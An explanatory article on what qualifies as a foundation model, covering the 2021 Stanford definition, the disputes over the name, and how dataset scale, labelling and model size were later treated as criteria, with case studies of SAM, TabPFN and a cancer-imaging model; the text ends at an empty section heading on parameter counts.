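# What counts as a foundation model: dataset scale, parameter count, range of tasks, and the disputes over each

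## The 2021 definition and how model size was added to it

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Developers build it once, often at great expense, and then they or others adapt it for uses such as answering questions, sorting photographs or flagging diseased tissue. The term comes from Stanford University, which announced a Center for Research on Foundation Models in August 2021. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report of more than 200 pages by over a hundred researchers, accompanied the announcement. Its examples were BERT, a Google model that reads text; GPT-3, an OpenAI model that writes text; and CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text.

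The name has since spread to models of speech, proteins, retinal scans and tissue slides, many of them far smaller than GPT-3. Authors and lawmakers deciding whether a model deserves the name now tend to check how much data it was trained on, how many parameters it has and how many tasks it can serve. The 2021 definition sets no threshold for any of these and does not mention parameters. Model size became a criterion later, although the Stanford report gave some basis for it.

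### Training, pretraining and adaptation

Nearly all of these models are neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. These start out random. Training means running an example through the network, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce the error, then repeating this for millions or billions of examples.

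Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. Bommasani and colleagues give 1.5 billion parameters for GPT-2 and 175 billion for GPT-3. A related measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Their Stanford report puts GPT-3's training compute above 1,000 petaFLOP/s-days. A machine performing 10^15 operations a second would do that much work in 1,000 days, or about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained for a long time can use more compute than a large one trained briefly.

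For most of the 2010s, researchers usually trained neural networks by supervised learning, in which people label every example ("cat", "tumour") and the network learns to output those labels. In *Pathology Foundation Models*, Ochi, Komura and Ishikawa (2024) estimate that labelling a slide costs about $12 if a pathologist earns $149 an hour and spends five minutes on it. A new disease or a new question means labelling again.

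Transfer learning spreads that cost by applying what a model has learned on one task to another. Developers usually do this through pretraining. They first train a network on a general task, which may be of no interest in itself, and then adapt it to the task they care about, called the downstream task. Computer vision researchers did this well before anyone spoke of foundation models. The Berkeley vision researcher Jitendra Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, recalls that in 2014 his group pretrained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then trained it further to detect objects in a different collection, PASCAL. But the pretraining still needed labels, so the cost of labelling limited how much of it anyone could do.

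Self-supervised learning removes the ceiling by making a task out of the data itself. BERT is the standard example. Its developers took ordinary text, hid some of the words, and trained the network to fill them in from the words on either side, as in "I like ___ sprouts". The hidden word is the label, so any text at all can serve as training material. For each gap the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one:

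error = −ln p(hidden word | surrounding words)

The error is about 2.3 if the network gives the right word a probability of 0.1, and about 0.7 if it gives it 0.5. Training lowers the average error over the whole body of text, and the network cannot lower it far unless its parameters come to reflect a good deal of grammar and of what tends to occur together. Schneider (2022) notes in *Foundation models in brief* that, surprisingly, a model trained to fill gaps turned out to be a good starting point for answering questions, judging the sentiment of a text and summarizing.

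GPT-3 was trained on a still simpler task, predicting the next word from the words before it. Such models are called language models. *Position* (2023), a paper on loose terminology in the field, quotes the textbook definition of a language model as a model that assigns probabilities to upcoming words or to sequences of words. Researchers used the term "*large* language model" imprecisely even before "large" was attached to "foundation model", so the paper proposes its own definition.

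Later tasks mostly use a pretrained model's embeddings. The network turns an input into a series of lists of numbers, and a list from near the end, called the embedding, works as a compact description of the input. A model that produces embeddings is called an encoder. Older systems gave each word a single fixed list, which worked badly for a word like "bank", Schneider's example, which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. BERT computes the list from the whole sentence, so the two meanings of "bank" get different lists. It can do this because it is a transformer, a network design from 2017 in which each part of the input can draw on every other part, and which runs efficiently on many processors at once. Ochi and colleagues stress that the accuracy of a downstream task depends heavily on the quality of the embeddings.

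Adaptation is any way of putting a pretrained model to such a task. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the new task, so that the model's own parameters change. A linear probe leaves them as they are. It takes the embedding *z* of each input and fits only a weighted sum for each category:

score = w · z + b

With embeddings of 1,000 numbers and two categories, a probe has only 2,002 new numbers to fit, compared with the millions or billions in the model. A probe that works well is therefore good evidence that the embedding already held the needed information. Prompting changes no numbers. The user describes the task in words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues from that text. The Stanford report calls this in-context learning and notes that GPT-3 could do it even though its makers had neither trained it to do so nor expected it.

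Fine-tuning a model requires access to its internals, particularly the gradients, which the training algorithm uses to determine which way to shift each parameter. Prompting may require only the ability to send the model text.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The Stanford definition circulates in two wordings. The shorter one defines a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data at scale" and adaptable to many downstream tasks. The longer one was in use by October 2021, when Bommasani and Liang, who co-wrote the Stanford report, answered its critics in *Reflections on Foundation Models*. They define foundation models as models "trained on broad data ..." and adaptable to "a wide range of downstream tasks". Schneider quotes the longer version, as do Ochi and colleagues.

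This small difference in wording matters for any test of size. In the shorter wording, "at scale" is part of the condition, so a reader can reasonably require scale of some kind. In the longer wording, it appears in a parenthesis that opens with "generally", so it describes the usual case. Neither version sets a minimum scale. In both, "at scale" describes the training and applies to the model's parameter count only by inference.

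The definition refers to "any model" and names no architecture or type of data. The report mentions related work on images, speech, tables, protein sequences and organic molecules, so the class was plainly meant to extend beyond text.

The definition sets no threshold for "broad data" either. Breadth means variety, not quantity, so a million nearly identical photographs would be a large but narrow dataset. In practice the two tend to go together, since the easiest way to get variety is to collect a lot of data. Schneider contrasts the roughly one million pictures in ImageNet's standard version with the 400 million from the internet used to train CLIP. The definition doesn't specify how much breadth a model needs, or whether a dataset can be broad within a single field such as pathology.

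The word "generally" in the parenthesis means that self-supervision is typical of the class but not required. The report explains that it is typical because self-supervised tasks need only unlabelled data and, by forcing a model to predict parts of its own input, can produce richer models than training on a short list of categories does. These reasons concern the method's usefulness, so a network pretrained on human labels can still qualify if its data are broad enough and it has enough uses.

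The definition also requires that a model *can* be adapted to "a wide range" of tasks, so a model that nobody has yet adapted may still qualify. It mentions fine-tuning only as an example, so probing and prompting can count too. It sets no minimum for "a wide range" and gives no rule for counting tasks.

So the definition consists of words of degree, with three well-known models as examples. Clear cases are easy to classify with it, but the rest are left to judgement. Anyone who wants to use it to argue that a small model is not a foundation model has to argue from the breadth of the data or the range of tasks, because it has no other criteria.

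Other parts of "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" do support the size test, and a reader could reasonably conclude from them that foundation models are very large. The report says that transfer learning makes foundation models possible, but "scale is what makes them powerful". It attributes that scale to better hardware, much more training data, and the transformer, which used the hardware to train "much more expressive models than before". It credits the more than hundredfold increase in parameters from GPT-2 to GPT-3 with the appearance of in-context learning. It also shows that the size of leading language models grew about tenfold a year, while hardware capacity took four years to grow as much.

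Still, according to the sentence about power, scale makes such a model good but is not what makes it possible. The report's history supports this reading. It dates the era of foundation models to the reception of BERT, which it calls a "sociological inflection point". Before 2019, self-supervised language modelling was one specialty within language processing, and afterwards nearly everyone in the field built on it. On this account, the era began when researchers came to accept a single model as the common starting point for many tasks.

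The report sums up the importance of foundation models in two words, *emergence* and *homogenization*. *Emergence* means that abilities arise in training without anyone having designed them, and the report ties it closely to scale. *Homogenization* means that many applications are built on the same few models, so an improvement or a flaw in one model affects every application built on it. This can happen with models of any size. If every laboratory in a specialty adapts the same small encoder, the encoder's faults will appear in every laboratory's results. People who care mainly about unforeseen abilities therefore have much more reason to want size in the definition than people who care mainly about shared points of failure.

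### A name for a role

The report's section on naming rejects the existing terms. It says "pretrained model" and "self-supervised model" described part of the technical side but would not convey to people outside machine learning why the change mattered. It considers "language model" too narrow because the class also covered images and much else. Bommasani and Liang later added that "pretrained model" suggests that everything noteworthy happens after pretraining, and that "self-supervised model" ties the class too closely to one training objective.

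Three other candidates came closer. "General-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model" conveyed that one model could have many uses, but suggested that it was finished, when in the authors' view it still needed adapting. (The European Union's AI Act nevertheless uses "general-purpose AI model".) "Task-agnostic model" described how developers train such a model, but not the implications for downstream applications.

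Bommasani and Liang list other names the center considered: base model, broadbase model, inframodel, platform model, polymodel, pluripotent model, generalist model and universal model. These all refer to breadth of use or to a place at the bottom of something, and none refers to size. "Foundation model" won after several weeks of debate and a tournament open to everyone at the center, though it was not everyone's favourite.

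"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" explains that the word "foundation" was chosen to specify a role. A foundation is incomplete by itself and serves as the common basis for what others build on it. The word was also meant to sound serious, because a badly made foundation endangers everything above it, and the paper acknowledges that nobody could yet tell whether these foundations were trustworthy. In their reply to critics, Bommasani and Liang gave each of the competing terms a different use: "foundation model" for the function of the broad class, "pretrained model" to draw attention to adaptation, and "large language model" to emphasize scale.

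### The quarrel over the word

The name drew criticism within days. "They renamed something that already had a name", Meredith Whittaker told a reporter for Emerging Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), calling the move "an attempt at erasure". Whittaker was then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry. Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper critical of large language models. Whittaker said that anyone who searched the web for "foundation model" would not find that history, and that the new term would separate the models from earlier criticism of them.

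Bommasani and Liang responded to the point without naming Whittaker. They argued that foundation models include all large language models and also some models of images, code, proteins and molecules, for which the older name would be wrong. They conceded that relevant history and criticism might become less visible or even disappear, and held that the remedy was to keep mentioning them. They also argued that the new term strengthens the criticism, because a fault in a language model matters more when many other systems are built on that model.

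Stanford has the stronger argument about how the terms relate, because not all foundation models are language models. Emerging Tech Brew had to correct its article, which at first implied that they were. Whittaker's point about the practical effect remains largely unanswered, though neither side offered any measurements. Whittaker was concerned with what people find when they search for a word, and Stanford's promise to keep mentioning the context in its own writing does little to change that.

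Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, had a different complaint. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), they took "foundation" in its everyday sense, as something builders can rely on without a second thought. Programmers can write a word processor because the operating system beneath it stores and fetches files with "essentially perfect reliability". They argued that a foundation for AI should likewise take in new information and use it dependably, reason soundly from one point to the next, extract the meaning of a text and judge whether it is valid. They set out seven requirements, including an up-to-date internal model of the world, reusable knowledge, common sense about time, space and causes, and a way to represent human values. They found that the pretrained models of 2021 supplied none of this reliably.

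Marcus and Davis cited several failures of language models as evidence. They gave GPT-3 a story in which someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. The linguist Allyson Ettinger had shown that BERT completes both "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" with "bird". Marcus and Davis also asked why the report used so grand a word as "foundation" when it admitted that the foundation's nature and quality were not fully understood. They concluded that relabelling pretrained language models in this way was misleading.

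Replying for Stanford, Bommasani and Liang explained that the group had chosen "foundation" over "foundational" because "foundational" implies that the models supply fundamental principles. Foundations can be shaky, they noted, but "shaky and foundational" is not idiomatic English. Liang, the center's director, had already told Emerging Tech Brew that the models were shaky foundations. He and Bommasani said the word describes a model's role within a larger system, and that they neither claimed nor believed that such models alone were the foundation of AI.

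Stanford's defence relied heavily on the distinction between "foundation" and "foundational". It is convincing about what the authors meant, and it answers the charge that they were vouching for the models' soundness. But careful writers on both sides of the argument soon stopped keeping the two words apart. Schneider's abstract, a little over a year later, uses "foundational models". The AI Now Institute also uses "foundational" in a 2023 critique of large-scale AI, where it argues that the term gives the models and their promoters an air of unquestionable scientific progress. The critique, which misdates the coinage to early 2022, also cites the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who complained in June 2022 that Stanford was pushing its own term for what the field had reasonably called "base models".

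Marcus and Davis called the models lousy at arithmetic and saw no natural way to connect them to databases. Current models routinely handle both. But the objection to the word "foundation" depends on whether it implies reliability, which is a question about meaning that better models do not settle.

Malik objected more to the name than to the technique. At Stanford's workshop that August, Malik called the term "horribly wrong", according to a *Wired* report relayed by Slashdot. Malik's written criticism is milder. Malik likes the idea of training large generic models and then fine-tuning them, and helped pioneer it, but thinks the name suggests a foundation for AI research as a whole, in succession to logic, expert systems, probabilistic graphical models and deep learning. Malik concedes that this may be a stronger claim than the authors intended. The argument against it comes from cognitive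 science, where many researchers hold that intelligence grows out of an agent's interactions with a physical and social world. Because language models have no senses or body, Malik called them "castles in the air", quite useful but without a foundation.

Bommasani and Liang quoted Malik's list of what AI needs, from perception and action to common-sense physics. They agreed that this kind of grounding was important but denied that foundation models must lack it. CLIP learns from images paired with text, MERLOT learns from YouTube videos with transcribed speech, and PIGLeT joins a language model to a neural model of how physical objects behave. These examples show that foundation models are not inherently confined to text. They are weaker evidence that such models can learn through interaction, which Malik also asked for, because a model trained on recorded video cannot affect the events it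 is trained on. Malik's argument fails as an objection to the definition, however, because the definition refers to downstream tasks and makes no claim about the future of AI research.

Several respondents also worried that the name would make one line of research look inevitable. Marcus and Davis quote Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who called the branding "a brilliant … PR stunt", and the linguist Emily Bender, who feared that exaggerated claims would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other work. Malik thought academia should back many approaches and leave the heavy investment in language models to large companies. Bommasani and Liang replied that the current trajectory was not inevitable, that their center included sceptics, and that pretrained models could work with methods such as causal networks and probabilistic programs.

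The dispute was heated but hardly dealt with model size. Critics asked whether the models were new, reliable or grounded, and who would benefit from the name. None of them proposed a minimum number of parameters for a foundation model.

### Where size came in

Schneider's short introduction of December 2022 is an early example of treating size as a mark of a foundation model. It quotes the Stanford definition in full, then adds that foundation models owe their success more to "the sheer size of models" and the amount and diversity of their training data than to technical improvements. A table contrasts them with "(early) deep learning". In it, foundation models use transformers rather than older network designs, are "very large" rather than "medium-large", learn by self-supervised training on very large amounts of unlabelled data rather than supervised training on smaller amounts of labelled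 data, and perform many diverse tasks rather than a few similar ones. The contrast is historical, between the models of 2022 and those of some years before.

Ochi and colleagues adapted that table for pathologists two years later. They relabeled the second column, which had described an earlier period, "nonfoundation model", and limited its models to a "single" task where Schneider had allowed a few similar ones. They kept the size contrast, with foundation models "very large" and the others "medium to large". The table had described two periods but now reads as a test of whether a model is a foundation model, and a medium-sized model of today fails it whatever its uses. Neither table gives a boundary between "large" and "very large". Ochi and colleagues also list ten pathology foundation models, with rows for slides, image patches, patients and the processors used in training, but no row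 for parameters, so a reader cannot check the models against the size criterion.

Other authors left model size out of the definition. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, name broad data, self-supervision and adaptability as the three features that set foundation models apart from their predecessors. They do call scale a defining feature of large language models, which are one type of foundation model.

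Stanford itself now includes model size in its description of foundation models. The online glossary of its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the parent body of the center that coined the term, has an undated, two-sentence entry titled *What are Foundation Models?* The entry describes them as "large-scale AI models, often transformers", and gives their scale as "typically billions of parameters".

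| Version | Data | Self-supervision | Tasks | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and Liang, 2021 | broad | general practice | a wide range | no criterion |
| Schneider, 2022 | very large amount, unlabelled | yes | many, diverse | "very large" |
| Ochi and colleagues, 2024 | very large amount | labelled data not used | many | "very large" |
| Lu and colleagues, 2025 | extensive and diverse, often web-scale | yes | a wide range | no criterion |
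| Stanford HAI, undated | vast amounts, broad and diverse | not mentioned | a wide variety | typically billions of parameters |

Two of these versions have three parts, but they share only data and adaptability. The third part is self-supervision for Lu and colleagues and size in the HAI glossary. A writer who appeals to "the three-part definition" of a foundation model could mean either, and the choice affects which models count. For example, an encoder with 300 million parameters, trained on varied unlabelled images and used for dozens of tasks, meets all three of Lu and colleagues' conditions but is smaller than what the glossary calls typical. A model with ten billion parameters, trained on a huge, varied set of human-labelled images, fits the glossary but fails Lu and colleagues' self-supervision condition.

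The three-part definitions are also looser in practice than they look. The 2021 definition said that foundation models "generally" use self-supervision. Lu and colleagues make self-supervision a distinguishing feature, but they then give ResNet as a canonical vision foundation model. ResNet is an image classifier from the mid-2010s, and its designers trained it on labelled photographs from ImageNet. The survey also allows that vision foundation models may learn from weak supervision. The glossary uses the word "typically", so it sets no minimum size either. Lawmakers in the United States, however, have since put parameter counts into their own definitions.

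Every version includes the data and the tasks, but only some include size or self-supervision. The glossary differs most from the original on what the name means. According to the glossary, "foundation model" emphasizes both the models' scale and their role as a shared base. In 2021, Bommasani and Liang had used "large language model" to emphasize scale and "foundation model" to emphasize the role.

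## Training data: how much, how broad, and whether it must be unlabelled

The phrase "trained on broad data at scale" combines two properties of a dataset, its size and its variety. Readers often add a third, the absence of labels, because the longer Stanford wording mentions self-supervision in a parenthesis. Each property can occur without the others. The photographs in ImageNet, for example, are varied but labelled. A hospital's archive of unread scans may be huge and unlabelled but show only one organ.

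### Why quantity does not settle diversity

Suppose a developer can pretrain on a million chest X-rays from one clinic or on fifty thousand from forty clinics. The first set is twenty times larger, but its images come from the same few machines and mostly from people who live nearby. Statisticians have a formula for a simple version of this choice, in which the aim is to estimate the average of some measurement, such as image brightness, across all clinics:

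error variance = σ² × [ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/n]

Here *n* is the number of images, *k* the number of clinics they come from in equal shares, σ² the total variation between images, and ρ the share of that variation that lies between clinics. If ρ is 0.1, the million images from one clinic give an error variance of about 0.1σ², the same as ten images drawn independently from all clinics. The fifty thousand from forty clinics give about 0.0025σ², the same as roughly 400 independent images. Adding images shrinks only the second term, so with a single clinic the error variance can't fall below 0.1σ².

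The 10 and the 400 are only illustrations, because a neural network learns far more than an average. Still, images from one clinic, however many there are, contain no information about how other clinics' machines differ from its own. A dataset can also be more diverse in one respect and less diverse in another. If the single clinic is a national referral centre, its million images may cover more rare diseases than the forty clinics' images do, and a developer who cares about rare diseases could reasonably call them the broader set.

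Experiments on real models support part of this. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) trained SAM, a Meta model that outlines objects in photographs, on 11 million images and on random samples of them. The model did about as well with one million images as with all 11 million, but much worse with 100,000. Because the samples were random, the million images kept roughly the same mix of subjects as the full set, so the result shows that a varied dataset can be larger than it needs to be. The experiment did not test the effect of reducing variety while keeping size the same.

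In *SAM 3*, a paper on a later version of the model, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier data collection for relying on "homogeneous web sources". After gathering most of their labelled images, they widened the collection in a separate phase to 15 datasets with different kinds of picture and text.

### Counts that do not compare

Developers of language models usually measure training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but some sources use gigabytes. A table in *Generative AI and foundation models in medical image* (Oda, 2025) uses both in one column, listing 570 gigabytes for GPT-3 and 15.6 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. At the usual estimate of roughly four characters of English per token, GPT-3's text comes to a little over 140 billion tokens, about a hundredth of Llama 3's.

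The size of a medical dataset depends on the unit counted. A patient may have several tissue slides, and software may cut each slide into thousands of tiles, so the same archive can contain hundreds of patients and millions of tiles. Pai, Bontempi and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers*, pretrained a model on 11,467 lesions (abnormal spots such as tumours, cysts and swollen lymph nodes) from 5,513 computed tomography (CT) scans of 2,312 patients. The number of patients, about a fifth of the number of lesions, is the better guide to how much human variation the training data covered.

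Labelled images can be counted by image or by label. SAM's 11 million training images have 1.1 billion masks, each marking the pixels of one object. For tables of numbers, the natural unit may be a whole table. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained the model TabPFN on about 100 million artificial tables.

| Training data | Headline count | Other counts for the same data |
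|---|---|---|
| Pai and colleagues' cancer-imaging model | 11,467 lesions | 5,513 scans; 2,312 patients |
| Segment Anything, 2023 | 11 million images | 1.1 billion masks |
| SAM 3, 2025, main image set | 5.2 million images | 52 million masks; 4 million phrases; about 146 million image–phrase pairs |
| TabPFN, 2025 | about 100 million tables | no real tables |

SAM 3's main training set has half as many images as the original SAM's 2023 set and about a twentieth as many masks. It also includes descriptive phrases, which the 2023 set lacked.

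Repetition also complicates the counts, because a figure for examples processed includes repeats and a figure for examples collected does not. Pai and colleagues ran through their lesions 100 times, making two randomly altered copies of each on every pass, so their network processed about 2.3 million lesion views from the same 2,312 people.

Counts of training data can also leave out the data used to pretrain a model's starting weights. Other researchers had already pretrained SAM's image encoder by hiding patches of pictures and having the network fill them in, and SAM's 11 million images do not include those pictures. SAM 3 also starts from a separately pretrained encoder. Its developers fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 to check the masks in its training set, so Llama's training text influenced which labels SAM 3 learned from, though no count of SAM 3's data includes that text. A rule requiring,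 say, ten million training examples would have to specify the unit, how to treat repeats and how far back to trace the weights.

### Breadth as usefulness

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few papers that try to define "broad" data. The white paper, by researchers from policy institutes, universities and AI companies, proposes rules for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable foundation models that could endanger public safety. An appendix quotes the Stanford definition but omits its words about scale and self-supervision, leaving breadth of data and range of tasks as the two features that separate foundation models from narrow ones. It suggests that data are broad if they cover "many economically or strategically useful tasks", a test met by Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages, but not by weather data.

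The suggestion is practical because a developer knows its training data in advance, and the white paper aimed to let a regulator decide before training whether a planned model falls under the rules. But it changes the meaning of breadth. The million X-rays from one clinic and the fifty thousand from forty count as equally broad, since both are data on reading chest X-rays, even if the resulting models would perform differently in a forty-first clinic. In the weather example, the data fail the test only if forecasting counts as a single task, since airlines, farmers and power companies all make money from forecasts. The test for data thus depends on how one counts tasks, so it is not independent of the requirement that a model be adaptable to many of them.

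Anderljung and colleagues thought the vague terms in their own proposal "may not be appropriate for a regulatory definition", although judges and regulators often rule on vague concepts. A regulator could instead list types of architecture, such as transformer-based language models, or behaviours, such as competently answering questions on many topics, and treat any planned model with those features as a foundation model. They found none of these options fully satisfying and called for more work.

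Their purpose also limits where the suggestion applies. They wanted to single out models with broad and possibly dangerous abilities, and preferred to leave harmful narrow models, such as one that designs toxic compounds, to more targeted rules. Leaving out a specialist medical model does not undermine that purpose, but it matters a good deal to a hospital department that wants to know whether such a model can serve as a common base for its own work.

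### A foundation model from 11,467 lesions

Pai and colleagues describe foundation models as large-scale models "trained on vast amounts of data", but they pretrained their own on 11,467 lesions, compared with CLIP's 400 million pictures. The lesions came from DeepLesion, a public collection of CT scans from one hospital, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health. The team set aside the other 5,051 lesions, which were labelled by location in the body, for later tests.

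Their method was contrastive learning, a form of self-supervised learning in which a network learns to give related images similar embeddings. They cut a cube of 50 millimetres a side around each lesion and made two altered copies, for example by rotating or flipping it. These formed a matching pair. Cubes from random places elsewhere in the scans served as non-matches. For a pair with embeddings *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ, the error in this family of methods is

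error = −ln [ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₖ)/τ) ]

where sim measures how closely two embeddings point the same way, the sum runs over the match and all the non-matches, and τ, which Pai and colleagues set at 0.1, controls how heavily close calls count. The error is small when the match stands out from the rest. No diagnosis or body part enters the formula. The cubes, however, are centred on lesions because radiologists had earlier measured and bookmarked each one, so experts had already told the developers where to look.

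Pai and colleagues then adapted the model to three tasks: naming a lesion's location, judging whether a lung nodule was malignant, and predicting two-year survival in lung cancer. They did this both by fine-tuning the model and by fitting a linear probe to its frozen embeddings. For comparison, they trained networks from scratch and adapted two other pretrained medical models, Med3D and Models Genesis.

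On malignancy, with 507 nodules for training and tuning, the fine-tuned model scored 0.944 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Fine-tuned Med3D scored 0.917, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model's advantage appeared when labels were scarce. With half, a fifth or a tenth of the labels, the probe on frozen embeddings beat every competitor on the first two tasks, even though a tenth of the malignancy labels covered only 51 nodules. The fine-tuned version's performance dropped sharply at a fifth, probably because there were too few examples to adjust a whole network well. Survival was much harder to predict. The probe scored 0.638 on one group of 420 patients and 0.653 on another of 133, beating every rival in both. In the smaller group, though, only its lead over a network trained from scratch was statistically significant.

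These results support the claim that the pretraining was useful, particularly to researchers with few labels, but they don't settle whether the data were broad. Readers who measure breadth within a field can count the model as a foundation model, since the lesions came from lungs, kidneys, livers, bones and elsewhere, but those who require a vast quantity of data or variety across many subjects will not. Those who insist most strictly on unlabelled data could also object to the radiologists' bookmarks.

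Pai and colleagues answer the complaint about quantity by noting that they knew of only one study that had pretrained on more three-dimensional CT data, with 24,000 scans. They also cite Cole and colleagues, who found that the benefit of more pretraining data levelled off and that data close to the eventual task helped a great deal. A critic can reply that the largest dataset in a small field may still be small, and that closeness to the task is nearly the opposite of breadth. The location task took its lesions from the same collection as the pretraining, so success there is weak evidence of transfer. The two lung-cancer tasks are better evidence because they used patients from other institutions. Pai and colleagues leave open whether more pretraining data would help and how the model performs across demographic groups.

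### A hundred million invented tables

TabPFN learned from no real data at all. It works on tables, such as a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement, and predicts the missing entries in one column from the rest. Hollmann and colleagues wrote a program that invents tables for it to practise on. The program first draws a random network of causes and effects with no loops, and computes a value for each point *i*:

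*z*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(values of the direct causes of *i*, random noise)

The functions *f* range from small neural networks to decision trees. The program feeds random numbers in at the starting points and passes them through the network. It records the values at some points as columns and the value at one other point as the target. Repeating this with new random numbers adds more rows. The program then hides some of the target values, and TabPFN is trained to predict them from the rest of the table.

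The collection of all tables the program might invent is called the prior. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which introduces another set of models trained only on artificial tables, gives the ideal prediction for a new row *x*\* after seeing a table *D*:

p(y\* | x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Here φ is one way of generating a table. The formula averages the predictions of every possible φ, weighting each by how plausible it is given *D*. Nobody can compute this integral for a realistic prior, so the network learns to approximate it. When a user supplies a real table, TabPFN uses the known rows to predict the rest without changing its parameters.

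Hollmann and colleagues trained TabPFN on invented tables to avoid privacy and copyright problems, a shortage of public tables, and the risk that test data would slip into training. On 57 real datasets of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better on average in a few seconds than conventional methods did after four hours of tuning. They also showed that it could generate data, produce reusable embeddings and be fine-tuned, and called these "key foundation model abilities".

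Later versions kept the approach. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Sidhoum and colleagues, 2026) again used only artificial tables, and *TabPFN-3.5*, a September 2026 report from the company Prior Labs, describes a generator that closely follows the one in *TabPFN-3*. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on TabArena, a standard benchmark for tables. Tuned conventional neural networks still lead on very large tables. They also lead when the test rows come from a later period or a new group, such as an unfamiliar hospital, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on such data if the table has no more than 100,000 rows.

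TabPFN easily passes a test of quantity if invented tables count as data. It also passes a test of diversity based on the variety of problems in the training data. It fails if "data" means records of the world. It also fails the usefulness test in *Frontier AI Regulation*, because an invented table is about no useful task, although people use the resulting models for credit scoring and clinical prediction. Whether the data is labelled is harder to judge. No person labelled it, but the target column works exactly as labels do, and Hollmann and colleagues call their method supervised. Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026), in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*, note that tables have no natural self-supervised task comparable to filling in hidden words. They regard the breadth of what a model learns as the defining trait of a foundation model, and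 include TabPFN. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* instead describes foundation models as learning by self-supervision from large amounts of unlabelled data. TabPFN does not obviously fit that description, though the paper's title applies the term "foundation models" to models for tables.

One argument for real data is that a generator contains only the patterns its programmers thought to include. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables. It cites Real-TabPFN, which improved on an earlier TabPFN through further training on real tables, and TabDPT, which was trained only on real tables. Prior Labs itself offered a version of TabPFN-2.5 further trained on real data. Defenders of invented data can accept that real tables help, because TabPFN's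 results show that a model can do without them.

Because the generator is a program, researchers can test its breadth directly. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) takes the same structural measurements of invented and real tables, then checks whether each benchmark table has a close neighbour among the invented ones. This test treats breadth as coverage and measures it only for the tables chosen as targets. Benchmark scores are less direct evidence of breadth. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) observes that the developers of TabPFN's second version changed the generator and the network's design together, so nobody can credit the gains to the generator alone. The same is true of TabPFN-3.5.

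### Masks drawn by people, then by a machine

Segment Anything is the clearest challenge to the idea that a foundation model must learn from unlabelled data. The model takes a picture and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and outputs a mask of the object there. The web has many photographs but few masks, so Mintun and colleagues had to make the masks.

Segment Anything collected its masks in three stages. Professional annotators first marked objects in 120,000 images using an early version of the model, producing 4.3 million masks. In the second stage, the model filled in the objects it detected with confidence and annotators added the rest, producing another 5.9 million masks on 180,000 images. In the third, the model generated masks automatically from a grid of points over each of the 11 million images, and only confident, stable masks were kept. By the end of the first stage, annotators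 needed 14 seconds a mask. At that speed, drawing all 1.1 billion masks by hand would have taken more than four million hours.

By default, the final SAM model was trained only on automatically generated masks, which reduced accuracy very little compared with using all three sets. But the model that generated those masks had been trained on masks drawn by people. A definition that bars human labels only from the final training set would therefore include SAM, while one that bars them from every stage of training would not.

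Instead of relying on that loophole, Mintun and colleagues quote the shorter Stanford wording, which does not mention self-supervision, and judge that their work fits it well. They acknowledge that the Stanford report stressed self-supervised learning, but say that most of SAM's abilities come from supervised training, which works well where a process like theirs can increase the number of labels. This is a good answer to the practical argument for self-supervision, which is that people cannot label enough data by hand. Oda repeats that argument for language models.

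SAM is weaker evidence against the argument that labels narrow what a model learns. Its annotators did not record what the objects were, and Mintun and colleagues could not see how to design simple prompts that would make it sort a whole picture into named categories. SAM 3 can find every "yellow school bus" in a picture, but only after its developers had collected millions of labelled phrases. On this view, each new kind of ability needs a new round of labelling.

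Yet a strict rule against labelled data would exclude SAM but admit UnSAM, even though someone building a larger system could use either in the same place. *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024) describes UnSAM, which also turns a click into a mask. Its developers found their first masks automatically, without human annotation, and then retrained the model on its own most confident predictions.

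Mintun and colleagues conceded that segmentation is only a fraction of computer vision and wrote that SAM's status as a foundation model would depend on "how it is used in the community". Other researchers have since called SAM a foundation model without requiring unlabelled data. *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024) calls it a large foundation model and says in the same sentence that its training was supervised. Meta's *SAM 3.1* page describes SAM 3 as a "unified foundation model".

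## Parameter count as a test, and why many reject it

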